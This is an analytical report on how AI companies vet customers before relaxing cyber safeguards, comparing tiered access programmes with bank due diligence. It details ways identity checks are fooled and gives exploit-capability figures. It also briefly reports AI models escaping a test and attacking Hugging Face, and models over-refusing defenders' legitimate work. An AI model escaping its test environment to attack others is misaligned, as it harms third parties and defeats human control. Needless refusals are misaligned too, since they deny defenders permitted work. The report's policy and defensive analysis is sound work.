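# Risk Profiling of AI Customers Who Seek Dangerous Cyber Capabilities

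## Why AI companies need to know who is asking

Risk profiling of AI customers means finding out who wants to use a dangerous capability of an AI model, what they want it for and how well the evidence supports their account. The company then checks the customer's later conduct against that account. In cybersecurity, the dangerous capability is finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer vetted customers models with fewer restrictions on this work than the public gets. A company decides whether to grant this access using a customer risk profile, which records who the customer is, what they intend to do, what supports their account, how risky access would be and what use the company should expect to see.

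An AI company might have one customer that a bank has hired to look for weaknesses in its online banking system, and another that wants to break into the same bank and has ties to a state with a record of cyberattacks. The example comes from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, which contrasts a genuine security firm with an unknown entity based in North Korea. BlueDot's version makes the decision look easy because the second customer's location is known. In practice, the AI company sees an account, an email address and whatever the applicant writes about itself, and a state-linked actor (a person or group working for a government or with its support) has every reason to write what the security firm would write.

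### One request, two purposes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner does not allow. For example, a bank's website might pass whatever a visitor types in its search box to the database without checking it. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw, in this case a line of text that makes the database return other people's account details. A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find vulnerabilities. A red team imitates a real attacker's whole operation, also with permission. It might send a bank employee a deceptive email, then try to reach the payment system before the bank's security staff notice. This work is dual-use, meaning that the same methods and results serve both defence and attack.

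Suppose both customers paste in the same file from the bank's software and type "find vulnerabilities in this code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost the same sentence as its example of a request that could lead to either a repair or a break-in. The file gives little indication of which will follow. The testing firm may have received it from the bank, while the second customer may have stolen it or downloaded it legally, since banks run a good deal of open-source software that anyone can read.

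Even a request for a working exploit would not show which customer is asking. The testing firm may well request one, because an exploit proves to the bank that the flaw is real and shows how far an intruder could get. The company also cannot rely on what customers say about their motives. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the company's safeguards for approved security professionals, forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but an attacker can hide that intent and falsely claim to have the bank's permission. The facts that distinguish the two customers lie outside the conversation. The testing firm has a contract with the bank and will report its findings there, while the attacker has no contract and will use what it finds.

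### What refusing everyone or helping everyone would cost

The answer to such a request is far more useful than it was a few months ago. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports on researchers' work with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of approved customers in November 2026. The researchers found 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software underlying many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were new. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. A July study with an earlier OpenAI model had produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits. Developers and security researchers had already inspected both Firefox and the Linux kernel for years.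 The testing firm could use results like these to fix vulnerabilities, while the second customer could use them to break into systems.

An AI company could refuse all such requests. This would immediately hinder defenders, and refusals already do so to some extent. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, as the companies tried to keep the same abilities from malicious hackers. Refusal may also do less than hoped to stop the second customer. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available from different providers, including open-weight models that users can run on their own machines. The argument is serious, though it also serves OpenAI's business, since the company sells security tools. If other models can do the work, an attacker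 who is refused can switch to one of them, while the testing firm, which is more likely to follow the rules, has to work more slowly.

Helping everyone would also help attackers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) accepts that models of this class might fix the many holes in digital networks much faster than human teams could, but warns that they could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. It cites a Google report that a criminal group had used AI to find a software flaw. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed a model named Astra in August 2026 after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. Even one malicious customer could do widespread harm, because a single exploit for widely used software works against every organisation that has not yet installed the fix.

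AI companies can partly avoid the problem without identifying their customers. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, where a malicious user can try to steer it. A product can instead run the model in the background and give the user only a finished item, such as a suggested patch. A bank that wants to repair its own code may need nothing more. However, a patch is of limited use to the testing firm, which has to attack the system and adapt as it goes. The company still has to decide which customers to trust when they need to direct the model themselves.

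### How banks check their customers

Banks have faced a similar decision for decades. A payment to a supplier can look the same on a statement as a payment that hides the proceeds of crime, so banks collect information about the people behind the payments. This is called customer due diligence, also often called "know your customer", or KYC.

When a new company that says it imports furniture applies for a business account, the bank first checks that the company exists and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. The bank then asks what the account is for and rates the risk based on the answers. A local shop with one owner might pass with simple checks, while a company with owners in several countries and no clear source of funds would face closer questions, which banks call enhanced due diligence. After the account opens, the bank monitors it. A furniture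 importer should pay manufacturers and shippers. If it starts receiving large sums from strangers and sending the money abroad the same day, the bank asks why, and if the bank is still suspicious, it reports the activity to the authorities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) traces these duties for US institutions to the Bank Secrecy Act and the later USA PATRIOT Act.

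The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body established by the Group of 7 countries in 1989. FATF (2012) contains its current Recommendations, last amended in June 2026, which countries put into effect through their own laws. Their guiding principle is the risk-based approach, under which the effort spent checking a customer should depend on the risk that customer presents. FATF (2025) made this principle more precise by replacing the word "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations. It defines a proportionate measure as one that corresponds to the level of risk the institution has identified and effectively reduces that risk. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and supervisors must look out for banks that do too much because they only partly understand the risks.

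FATF made the change because about 1.4 billion people had no bank account, and it wanted banks to feel confident using simplified checks so that more people could have one. It also now counts dealing with customers remotely as an example of potentially higher risk only where the institution has not taken suitable precautions. AI companies deal with nearly all their customers remotely, so by this reasoning distance alone would be a poor ground for suspicion.

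Due diligence in banking is expensive, and both banks and customers have evaded it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them, and reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people began splitting their money across days and accounts to stay below the threshold, which is called "structuring". Others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper.

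### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

AI companies most resemble banks in their basic situation. Most customers are honest, a single transaction seldom reveals the dishonest ones, and the company can keep watching customers after the first check and withdraw its service. Egan and Heim made this last point about rented computing power. A government cannot recall a chip after export, but a provider can shut off remote access at any time. An AI company can do the same with access to a model. It can also ask for much of the same paperwork as a bank, since a genuine testing firm will already have given its bank proof of registration and ownership.

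An AI company cannot take back an answer it has given. If a customer obtains an exploit on Monday and the company closes the account on Tuesday, the exploit still works on Wednesday. A bank can at least freeze money that remains in an account. Checking customers before giving them access is therefore more important for an AI company than for a bank, and slow monitoring is less useful.

Permission is a further complication with no close counterpart in banking. The furniture importer's bank needs to know about the importer when it moves its own money, but when the testing firm attacks a banking system, the AI company needs to know both about the firm and whether the target bank, which may have no dealings with the AI company, has agreed to the attack. Even a genuine firm with verified owners and a long record can test a system it has no permission to test.

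An AI company can see more of its customers' activity than many other businesses can. Egan and Heim found that computing providers could collect statements of purpose but would struggle to verify them, partly because some providers design their services so that they cannot look at a customer's data. An AI company that keeps prompts and answers can read what customers asked for, although doing so reduces their privacy. It still cannot see what customers do with the answers on their own machines.

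Banks also work within a wider reporting system that AI companies lack. In the United States, a Treasury agency enforces the rules and receives the reports, and the Egmont Group links 166 national financial intelligence units that share what they learn. Egan and Heim thought computing providers would also need a way to share information, so they could spot a customer who splits a project between them, but noted that US antitrust law might restrict sharing between competitors. AI companies could face the same difficulty if an applicant rejected by one applies to another.

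### From computing power to the models themselves

Early plans to apply due diligence to AI focused on the developers of models more than their users. Microsoft had already called for a know-your-customer scheme when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed version in October 2023. They wanted the US government to require providers of computing power, mostly cloud companies, to identify any customer whose project used more than a set amount of computation. The initial threshold would be about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would check company registers and owners, ask for a general description of the project, watch for use that did not match it, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs included unclear funding and strong links to a country of concern.

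That scheme would have missed the second customer because it dealt with the training of powerful models. Someone who wants to attack a bank doesn't need to train a model when an ordinary account gives access to one that another company has built. Egan and Heim noted that less advanced models could already assist malicious cyber activity, and left such risks to other safeguards. Their idea of comparing a customer's use with its stated purpose still applies here.

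BlueDot moved the checks to the point where a customer uses the model. It described five measures that an AI company could take:

- verify the customer's identity, for example with an identity document or a photograph;
- ask about the intended use, and for evidence that the customer uses high-risk capabilities responsibly;
- develop a customer risk profile, which in BlueDot's narrower sense sets out what activity would count as suspicious;
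- monitor what goes into the model and what comes out;
- report suspicious activity to law enforcement.

Monitoring is of little use without a customer profile, because exploit code in the answers would be normal for the testing firm but odd for a customer who had asked for help with a bakery's website. BlueDot also acknowledged that checks take time and money, can keep some people and businesses out, and tie a person's verified identity to conversations that may be very private. It suggested that the checks might be temporary, with a capability released to everyone once society has adapted and it is no longer dangerous. It added that no such scheme existed.

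OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026. Two months later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it listed "strong KYC and identity verification" among its methods for deciding who gets more advanced capabilities. OpenAI wrote that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access. Anthropic started more narrowly in April with Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to organisations that secure critical software. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) put their number at about 40, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

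The two companies have since moved closer together. In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two levels, and in November it limited GPT-6 Cyber to a select group at the higher level. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* presents the two levels as a way to match capabilities to defenders' work. Anthropic opened the lowest of its three levels to individual researchers in October. Shao reported that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. None of these programmes requires every programmer to verify their identity. Under Anthropic's rules, anyone can still use the generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Verification becomes relevant for work such as validating exploits or running a penetration test.

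## Deciding which capabilities need vetting

Before vetting anyone, an AI company has to sort cyber work into three groups: work open to every customer, work that needs approval, and work it refuses to everyone. This determines how many people face vetting. A programmer fixing a bug in a shop's website has to prove who they are if the company requires approval for too much, while a group attacking a bank can get working exploits from an ordinary account if it requires approval for too little.

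### Three ways to release a capability

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI system's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It has three forms. Under "promote access", a company opens a capability to everyone or encourages defenders to use it, for example by paying their costs. Under "manage access", it offers the capability to customers who pass checks, and often gives more to those it trusts most. Under "deny by default", it refuses everyone except a few chosen defenders.

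The choice depends mainly on how much damage the model could help someone do. That is hard to estimate directly, so a company can use the model's skill as a rough substitute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, grades cyber skill by the human expertise a task would need. On its scale, 0 means no skill, 2 means an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 4 means an expert, and 6 means a well-resourced state. If a model reaches 5 at writing exploits and 2 at everything else, the company should treat it as a 5, because an attacker would use it to write exploits. Skill at that level points towards deny by default, unless safeguards can reliably stop the model from using it.

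The decision also depends on the customers. The maker of a widely used operating system can protect millions of people by fixing one flaw, and it probably has the staff to keep its own account secure. A small water utility may need help just as badly, but an intruder could more easily take over its account and use the model through it. Restricting a capability also achieves less when attackers can get it from another model.

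Each approach has drawbacks. Promoting access leaves the company with little control over who benefits. Managing access takes staff and technical controls, and the checks delay honest customers. Denying access by default keeps the capability from most criminals, but it leaves most defenders unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals a similar model.

A company can use all three approaches at once. In October, Anthropic (2026) promoted access by launching a free service that regularly scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities with its strongest models. In the same week, it opened a managed programme for people who need to direct the models themselves. Six months earlier, when it first announced a model with these skills, it had denied access to nearly everyone.

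### Work refused to everyone

Some work has so little honest use that vetting could not justify it. Anthropic bans the following for every customer, however thoroughly it has checked them:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with stated malicious intent.

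Cycode, a software security company, described the same division when it joined an earlier version of Anthropic's programme. Anthropic kept blocking work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, but was willing to unblock dual-use work for approved customers.

Some of these bans are easier to enforce than others. A classifier, an automated system that labels requests and can block them, has a fair chance of recognising a denial-of-service tool from the code. Extortion is harder to detect because it is a purpose, which a customer can leave out of the request, so the company still has to rely on its checks of the customer.

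The boundary between the refused group and the approval group also moves. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* listed credential theft among the activities that safeguards would still block for approved defenders. In August, OpenAI published an example in which a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. Cookies can keep a user signed in to a website, so a thief who copies them may not need a password. A red team could use the same tool to show a bank that one stolen laptop would expose its systems. OpenAI's previous cyber model had refused the request, so OpenAI appears to have moved at least part of this work into the approval group.

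### From a risk rating to a restriction

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. It later announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. In September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

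GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further security training. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a blog report based on OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI also rates this model Critical. The report includes results from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5% of the tasks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

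A developer can release a model to the public even if it has a Critical rating. OpenAI released Astra widely, but the public version does defensive tasks while OpenAI restricts its other cyber capabilities. So customers usually need vetting only for certain kinds of work, and can use the model for everything else without approval. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk than from the general public.

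AI developers restrict a model's capabilities by putting classifiers around it and by training it to refuse some requests. OpenAI's lower level of access, Daybreak Blue, removed the classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on. Sol still refused the most sensitive work, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and offered it only at the higher level, Daybreak Red.

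OpenAI measured the difference with requests to chain exploits together, bypass logins and gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test covers only advanced requests, so it shows little about how much Blue helps with everyday defence. For the two customers in the bank example, though, the boundary that matters most is the one between Blue and Red. An attacker who talked their way into Blue in August would still have been refused nearly all of this work, while one who got into Red would have been refused very little.

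A demonstration from May shows more clearly what the lower level adds. OpenAI asked its models for an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With ordinary safeguards, the general model of the time refused and offered safer help, such as a program to check whether a site used an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live website. The general model refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the site, which was a test server. Writing an exploit for a laboratory and using it on a live system were thus in different groups, although much of the code was the same.

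### Anthropic's three levels

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It said the conservative safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and that it was still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure programming. Customers who need more access can apply for one of the levels below.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
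|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Running security operations, responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, writing rules to detect attacks, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing attack tools and exploits | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
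| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | No set target |

The bank's own security staff would probably need only Defense Access. The testing firm would need Red Team Access and separate approval to work for clients. If the firm's job were to attack the infrastructure that moves money between banks, it would need Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews with the US government. To qualify for this level, an applicant has to explain which activities it cannot carry out with Red Team Access, even if it runs critical infrastructure.

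A penetration tester who works alone can get only Defense Access. That level covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but not developing exploits or carrying out a full penetration test. Anthropic therefore requires testers to belong to an organisation to get access for offensive work, whatever their skill or record.

All three levels include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and differ only in how far Anthropic relaxes the models' cyber safeguards. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place. Even approved customers may have some permitted work blocked while Anthropic refines its classifiers. An organisation waiting for a higher level gets a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies, so a testing firm can at least start analysing the bank's vulnerabilities. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, which helps a firm that forgot a document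 but also lets a dishonest applicant keep adjusting its story.

### OpenAI's two levels and a separate approval

OpenAI lets anyone use its models, with ordinary safeguards, to review code for security, fix vulnerabilities, plan for likely attacks and do general defensive work. Daybreak Blue is for sorting vulnerabilities by importance, analysing malicious software, detecting and responding to attacks, and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, which OpenAI says include penetration tests, red teaming and exploit development.

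The level also determines which models relax their refusals.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
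| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Under the exception for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, someone with Blue access can get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says some may have Red as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The same researcher could get relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access. Anthropic limits the work an individual can do but allows its strongest models for that work, whereas OpenAI limits both the work and the models.

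Every organisation with Red approval can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI has to verify the organisation's security arrangements before the model will work. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny. If it does, the extra step will have been a way to release a stronger model gradually rather than a permanent third level.

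### Google, Microsoft and the cloud route

Google offers Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders and, like Microsoft, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A bank that already buys its computing from Microsoft can use Claude there, but Anthropic, as the model's developer, decides whether to relax the safeguards. The bank applies to Anthropic and links its Microsoft subscription to the application.

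This differs from Egan and Heim's proposal, which made computing providers responsible for checking customers. An advantage of this arrangement is that the developer knows what its model can do and which safeguards it is relaxing, but it depends on the cloud service having suitable controls. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not yet support the human review of suspicious activity that Anthropic normally requires, so only customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can use the programme there.

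### Why approval does not switch the capability on

A bank may employ thousands of people, of whom a few dozen test its systems. If approval reduced refusals for the whole bank, a dishonest employee in another department, or an attacker who took over any employee's account, could get exploits more easily. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let an organisation limit this access to a small part of its account. On Anthropic's developer platform, this part is called a workspace and has its own members. OpenAI calls the equivalent a project.

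At OpenAI, approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for chosen users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is still off by default, and the user must switch it on before making a request. A tester can leave it off while writing an ordinary report and turn it on to check an exploit. Leaving it off when it isn't needed also limits harm from the model itself. OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from deliberate misuse and from misalignment, when a model pursues something its user did not intend.

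Anthropic also requires administrators to assign access on most of its products, and they cannot assign it to the default workspace. On Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, however, approval takes effect automatically. On a Team plan it applies to every user, so a small company cannot limit relaxed safeguards to its one security specialist. Anthropic offers only Defense Access on these plans, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

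Separating the work also keeps outsiders away from the capability. Suppose the bank runs a customer service chatbot on the same account that its testers use. If the relaxed safeguards covered the chatbot, anyone who visited the bank's website might be able to ask it for an exploit, even though no AI company had checked them. OpenAI tells organisations to turn Daybreak on only for internal projects. Anthropic enforces the user limits for Red Team and Specialized Access. Administrators count towards them, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

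Customers cannot simply buy approval. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee Daybreak access, and that it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic requires a paid account, but payment only makes a customer eligible to apply. A state-linked group can afford a subscription as easily as the testing firm can, so willingness to pay does little to tell them apart. Selling access to the highest bidder would also give a company's sales staff a reason to overlook doubts about a large customer.

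These controls have limits. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who argued that safeguards in a model were never the main means of controlling an AI agent. An organisation needs to see what the agent is doing and restrict what it can reach, and only the organisation's own systems can enforce that. For example, a workspace setting can stop the wrong employee from using the model to attack a server, but an approved tester's agent could still stray into the bank's live payment system if the bank has left the route open.

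### Few levels or many

A company with a single access level has to apply one standard to very different work. A standard suited to the malware analyst lets the exploit developer in too easily, while a stricter one makes the analyst wait weeks for access to something that is not very dangerous. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would be hard to meet if every application needed the same review as a request to test a power grid.

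Goller called OpenAI's two levels a good first step. He said Red limits the harm the most permissive models can do. He also said Blue fills a gap that had left defenders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use leading models during a cyberattack on their company. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of a test in July. People responding to an attack need help within hours and seldom need to develop new exploits, so a lower level with a quick review serves them well, as long as they apply before the attack.

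More levels can match access to risk more closely, but each one adds a rule for customers to understand and a decision that reviewers could get wrong. OpenAI's programme has only two named levels, yet a customer already has to know their own approval level, their organisation's approval level, which model they are using and whether Daybreak is on. OpenAI has also changed the rules for Astra, adding the exception for some Blue users in a later version of its help page. A tester whose request is refused may struggle to tell whether it was forbidden or a setting was wrong.

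What separates the access levels also affects how easily they can be enforced. Anthropic's boundary between Red Team and Specialized Access depends largely on the target, because testing an online shop and testing a power grid can involve similar techniques but have very different consequences. This boundary may be hard to enforce, since a customer can describe a power grid's control software as something less important. OpenAI requires extra approval for a specific model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is easy to enforce because its systems can check whether an account may use the model before the model answers anything. But this check does not stop an approved customer from using the model on the wrong target.

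A sensible programme would add a level only where the possible harm changes sharply and the company can tell which side of the boundary a request falls on. By that standard, the division between analysing attacks and developing them is well worth having. There is a strong case that the possible harm rises sharply at Anthropic's top level, but a weaker one that the company can tell which requests belong there. The small number of permitted users partly makes up for this, since Anthropic can watch 25 people at an organisation more closely than several hundred.

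### Invitation or application

Anthropic began by choosing its customers itself. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

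Anthropic was cautious because its safeguards were not ready. It planned to develop ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and to try them first on a less risky model. CyberScoop reported in June that the company was still refusing to release models of this class to the public because it lacked safeguards that could prevent serious misuse. Inviting organizations avoids much of the difficulty of vetting them. Anthropic did not have to investigate whether Apple was a front for a foreign intelligence service, and Apple could fix flaws affecting a vast number of people.

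Access by invitation favours organisations that the AI company already knows. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access could help them against competitors that Anthropic had not chosen. A small testing firm had no comparable way to get access, even if a bank depended on its work.

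Anthropic widened the group in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the newcomers included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, which extended the program to more of the infrastructure that attackers target. Anthropic was still deciding whom to include. In October, it invited any qualifying organisation or individual to apply for the models that followed Mythos Preview. Within six months, Anthropic had moved the capability from denial by default in April to managed access.

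Open application is fairer because applicants can see the requirements and a little-known firm can meet them. It also brings in people the company would never have thought to invite. But it creates more work, which has already delayed Red Team Access, and it increases the risk of deception, because attackers can also read the requirements and prepare an application that appears to satisfy them. Good checks therefore matter much more than they did when Anthropic picked its partners by hand.

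AI companies still give some customers access by invitation. OpenAI is selecting which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber first, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the level with the most demanding review for newcomers. Starting with a small chosen group seems reasonable for a new and unusually dangerous model, as long as the company explains how others can eventually join. A small group gives the company time to find faults in its safeguards while few people can exploit them.

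Some defenders will not apply even when they can. A water utility with one overworked technician may not know that the programme exists, or may lack the time to use what the model finds. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not reduced cyber risk enough. Its new programme for critical infrastructure gives defenders access to its models and sends engineers to work with them on site.

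## Verifying who the customer is

Once an AI company has decided which work needs approval, it has to find out who is applying. Suppose both customers in the bank example apply as penetration testing firms. The company needs to know whether each firm exists, whether the person applying belongs to it, and who controls it. The state-linked group could apply in the name of a real testing firm that it has no connection to. It could also set up its own firm and have the director apply under their real name, in which case only a check on who controls the firm would reveal a problem.

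### Checking a person

People usually prove their identity online by photographing a government document and taking a live selfie with a phone. Software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

The document check tests for signs of forgery. If it works, it establishes that a government issued the document to someone with this name, date of birth and face, but the applicant may have stolen it. Liveness detection uses the selfie to check that a living person, not a printed photo or a mask, is in front of the camera. Comparing the selfie with the document's photo then ties that person to the document.

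Someone who honestly passes all three steps has shown who they are, but not what they plan to do. State-linked attackers also have an advantage over ordinary criminals, because their state could issue them a genuine passport in a false name.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires applicants to have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and student cards. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them if someone appeals. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets similar rules but also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Both companies say only that they may ask for a selfie, and a stolen passport is easier to use when they don't.

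OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify more. This makes it harder for one willing person to get access for many others.

### How often the checks fail

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested commercial systems at a US government-backed facility in Maryland. The Department of Homeland Security ran the rally with the Transportation Security Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The organisers set minimum standards for stopping fraud and for accepting genuine people.

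| Check | Systems tested | Met every minimum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the document is genuine | 7 | 1 | Five accepted too many fraudulent documents |
| Whether the selfie matches the document | 16 | 10 | Nine accepted too many impostors who were demographically similar to the real person |
| Whether the person is live, with the user following instructions | 6 | 1 | Four rejected too many genuine people |
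| Whether the person is live, from the image alone | 12 | 1 | Eleven accepted too many attacks |

Results were worst for document validation. The testers used genuine documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a Homeland Security laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents but still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones.

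Software was much better at comparing faces, but Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. An attacker who can choose between several stolen passports would pick one that belongs to someone similar. The strongest systems still made few false matches. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%.

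Liveness detection fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best system that judges only an image accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people. One system that gives the user instructions stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine people. Some vendors have identified themselves, but the organisers kept them anonymous, so the results do not show how well Persona's checks would do.

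Different checks catch different impostors, so multiplying these error rates together would understate an impostor's chance of passing all three steps. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged document is a live person whose face matches the portrait, so only the document check, the weakest of the three, can catch them. Someone with another person's genuine passport passes the document check and has to defeat the liveness detection or the face comparison. A hostile applicant who uses their own name and passport passes all three checks without any deception.

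The errors also affect how a company should treat a rejection. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 10 of them use forged documents. The system with error rates of 0.6% and 13.8% would reject about six of the 990 honest applicants and about nine of the 10 forgers, so about two in five rejections would be mistakes. A company should therefore look more closely at a failed check before concluding that the applicant is hostile. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts contact it for help, whereas OpenAI does not allow anyone to override a verification result manually.

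Liveness systems wrongly reject more genuine people in poor conditions. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial systems on 634 volunteers with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine people. In good office lighting with staff to help, seven of the nine wrongly rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. Only four did so when volunteers used an automatic capture app on their own, and only one did so in low light. In low light, one system rejected 66% of genuine people using an iPhone 14 but 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

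Howard and colleagues also estimated that, for a typical system, low light multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four and automatic capture roughly doubled them. A system that wrongly rejects 1.4% of people in an office would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The study did not measure how many attacks got through.

Anthropic allows several attempts and advises people to retake a failed photo in better light. Allowing retries is reasonable given these results, but it also gives impostors more chances. If a system accepts 1.7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker with three attempts has a 5% chance of success.

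### AI-generated faces and documents

Official tests are less informative about AI-generated fakes. Liveness tests mostly deal with objects held up to a camera, such as a printed photo or a mask. An attacker can instead feed a digitally altered image into the system as though it came from the camera, which is called an injection attack. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) found that researchers test these two kinds of attack separately, and that no common framework covers both. A vendor with excellent results against masks may therefore do badly against injected images.

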